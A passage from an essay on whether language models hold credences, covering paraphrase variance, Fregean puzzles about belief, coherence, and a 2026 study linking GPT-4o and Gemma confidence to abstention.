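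A more flexible version of this position, and the idea behind generalizability theory, is that either source can be noise, depending on what the measurement should generalise over. If a company's software always sends wording 1, the company needs the 0.9 and can ignore the response to wording 4. If a chatbot's users choose equally often among the four wordings, they will get answer A 70% of the time at temperature 1, and the differences between wordings are part of what the company needs to know. Zhu applies this reasoning to judges and recommends reporting a grading system's reliability for a single wording rather than for an average over several, because such a system normally uses only one.

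Zhu also found that a common measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. The 0.522 therefore mostly reflected the set of answers the judge was grading, not the judge's reliability.

Letting the purpose of a measurement decide which variation to include is good advice for people who build systems, but it doesn't settle what the model believes. The company with fixed software would report 0.9 and the chatbot company 0.7, for the same model and the same proposition. If the model has one credence in that proposition, that credence can't depend on how a company sells access to the model.

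### A different credence for each wording

People can believe something under one description and doubt it under another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* uses the example of Istanbul and Constantinople, which are the same city. Someone who knows that Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia might not believe that Constantinople does. Saul Kripke's character Pierre grows up in France believing "Londres est jolie" (London is pretty). He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English there, and denies that "London" is pretty, because he doesn't realise that it is the city he calls "Londres". Pierre's reasoning may be perfectly good even though he is missing this fact.

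In *Probability and Propositions*, Chalmers uses cases like this to argue that a credence depends on more than which person and property it is about. Utterson knows that Dr Jekyll has a property P. He also knows that 1 in 10 people with P have schizophrenia, but 9 in 10 people with both P and another property, Q, do. He then sees that Mr Hyde has Q. Jekyll and Hyde are the same man, so if only the person and property mattered, Utterson would have learned that Jekyll has Q and should raise his credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia from 0.1 to 0.9. But he has no evidence that Jekyll is Hyde, so raising it would clearly be wrong.

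In *Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence*, Chalmers concludes that credences attach to something finer than the people and properties they concern, and proposes that they attach to sets of scenarios that are possible as far as the thinker can tell. Some of Chalmers's opponents say instead that a person can believe the same proposition under different "guises", as Fitts explains. On either view, there may be no single number to measure. If a model hasn't connected the names George Orwell and Eric Blair, it could have a credence of 0.9 in a claim about Orwell and 0.1 in the same claim about Blair, and the average of 0.5 would describe neither credence.

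Unlike Pierre's case, most paraphrases involve no hidden identity. "Is 3691 a prime number?" and "Is the number 3691 prime?" use the same terms. On Chalmers's account, "yes" should be the correct answer to both in the same scenarios, so they call for the same credence. "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?" is a harder case, because someone could understand it and the first question without noticing that they are equivalent. Researchers could check this by asking the model whether two wordings must have the same answer. If it answers yes but still gives them different answers, a failure to recognize the equivalence doesn't explain the difference.

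A model could still have two real credences that conflict. Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a standard that credences can fail to meet, not as a condition for having them. Their definition even allows a model's credences in *p* and not-*p* to sum to more than 1.

Incoherent credences lead to a guaranteed loss on bets, and they are also less accurate than they need to be. Hofweber and colleagues show this using the philosopher James Joyce's result that, for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whichever claims are true. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in both A and B, and exactly one of them is true. Whichever it is, the squared errors add up to 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, compared with 0.50 if both credences were 0.5. Coherence therefore matters if the goal is for a model's credences to be accurate.

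Differences between ordinary paraphrases could reflect real but irrational changes in the model's credence, in which case averaging them would hide a fault in the model. But this doesn't explain all the differences. The instruction to give a short guess, which caused much of the change in Kim and Kang's scores, probably affected how the models phrased their replies rather than what they believed.

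### Does the variation disappear with more data?

More calls remove Monte Carlo error but neither of the two spreads, so this test can't tell us which spread is the model's uncertainty.

Icard lists responsiveness to evidence among the core features of a subjective probability. Researchers could add a passage to the prompt that plainly states the answer. If the model was unsure because it lacked the information, the probability of the right answer should then approach 1 under every wording, and answers should vary less across both repeated samples and rewordings. If the answer still changed with the wording, the model would probably be misreading some of the questions. This test could distinguish ignorance from misreading, but it wouldn't separate what sampling measures from what rewording measures.

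### Does it survive changes that preserve meaning?

The between-wording spread fails this test by definition, since it consists of changes that appear when the words change and the meaning doesn't. The within-wording spread can show the same amount of uncertainty under every wording even when the model's credence changes. In the constructed example, the within-wording variance is 0.09 under all four wordings, but the credence in A is 0.9 under three of them and 0.1 under the fourth, where the model favours B. A researcher who compared only variances or entropies would miss this reversal.

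How often a model's answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded depends on training. The X-ray model that Sadanandan and Behzadan tested became much more stable after training that rewarded consistent answers. A model can become more consistent this way without learning anything about X-rays, so low variance between wordings is weak evidence of knowledge if the developer has trained for it.

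Changing the temperature also leaves a question's meaning unchanged, but it changes the within-wording spread. An average over many wordings, at a fixed temperature, is more likely to stay stable when the wordings change. Researchers could test this by computing the average from two separate sets of wordings. Different people or models should write the two sets, because a single writer might bias both in the same direction. If the wordings were drawn at random from a population like the one in the example, with 20 in each set, the difference between the two averages would have a standard deviation of 0.11 even if every probability were exact. If the averages matched, they would at least measure something stable about the model, though perhaps not a belief.

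### Does it predict what the model does?

Frank Ramsey, a founder of subjective probability theory, described a degree of belief as the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. Language models can act on their confidence by declining to answer when it is low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do.

GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. The researchers divided the logits from a single prompt by 4.1, a temperature that gave good calibration on other questions, and took the resulting probability of the chosen option. They separately asked the model to rate its answer in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. The new prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although they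 all had one.

The model abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and more often when its earlier confidence was low. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a rescaled probability of about 0.77, and an increase of 0.1 lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. That probability was measured with a different prompt, and the model's top choice among the four options changed between prompts on 18% of questions. Because the probability still predicted abstention, some of what it measured carried over to the new prompt.

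The relationship was weak, with a pseudo-*R*² of 0.106 for the rescaled probability, where 1 would be perfect prediction. GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions, but this raised its accuracy only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so answering only the questions with the highest probabilities would normally have raised accuracy much more.

Kumaran and colleagues ran GPT-4o 20 times on each question at temperature 0.8, with the options in different orders, and recorded how often it was right, not how often its answers agreed. A question that the model always got wrong in the same way would therefore score zero. This measure of difficulty predicted abstention poorly, with a pseudo-*R*² of 0.019, but that doesn't count against the sampling estimate, because they didn't test a vote share or an average over paraphrases.

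An estimate from a few samples could still do badly on this test. If only two options had non-negligible probability, a rescaled value of 0.77 would correspond to 0.993 at temperature 1. All ten samples would then agree 93% of the time, so the vote share would rarely show how close the model was to abstaining, even though the underlying probability could predict its behaviour.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. They found the pattern by comparing questions where Gemma 3 27B strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with questions where it only slightly preferred one. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 7.0% with the pattern added at full strength, and 66.5% with it subtracted.

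Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from the abstention option to the real answers. I would read this more cautiously, because they chose the pattern using the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The model replied by greedy decoding, so it abstained exactly when that gap was negative. A pattern that only made the model more willing to answer, without changing its belief in any answer, could produce much the same result. The link between abstention and the earlier probabilities avoids this problem, because the researchers measured those probabilities when the model had no option to abstain.

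In all four models in the study, the confidence stated in words also predicted abstention, even after the researchers accounted for the rescaled probability. Stated confidence was nevertheless worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A measure that is worse at identifying mistakes can therefore still add information about what a model will do, which is evidence against treating the answer distribution as the whole of a model's confidence.

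Both measures may reflect a shared internal state. In Gemma, internal activity just before the answer explained 58% of the variance in the rescaled probability and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues call the two measures partial readouts of a richer internal state. These results support the idea that the noisy measurements reflect a hidden state, but they don't clearly support the idea that this state is a single credence. The correlation between the two measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4 across the models, and the researchers think the internal state has more than one component. They also didn't test whether rewording the question changes that state.

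A model's behaviour also depends on how its instructions are worded. In the last experiment, the researchers told models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. With the instruction that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. They used the paraphrase with the highest abstention rate. This is a reasonable way to test whether Gemma can use its confidence, but it doesn't show how often Gemma would do so under an ordinary instruction.

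It is also unclear whether the paraphrases made Gemma less confident in its answers or made it follow the instruction more closely. The same problem affects comparisons between models, because a model can abstain out of caution as well as doubt. When GPT-4o had a rescaled probability of 0.8, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly, using that probability as its confidence, would have answered until the threshold reached 80%.

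A new experiment could use abstention to test whether differences between wordings are measurement noise. Researchers would measure the probability of an answer under several wordings of a question, then give the model the option to abstain under each wording. If the differences are only errors in measuring one credence, the average probability from the other wordings should predict abstention under a given wording at least as well as the probability from that wording does. If the model has a separate credence for each wording, the probability from that wording should predict better. The result might depend on the kind of rewording, so the experiment should include some rewordings that replace a name, such as "George Orwell" with "Eric Blair", and others that change only the style.
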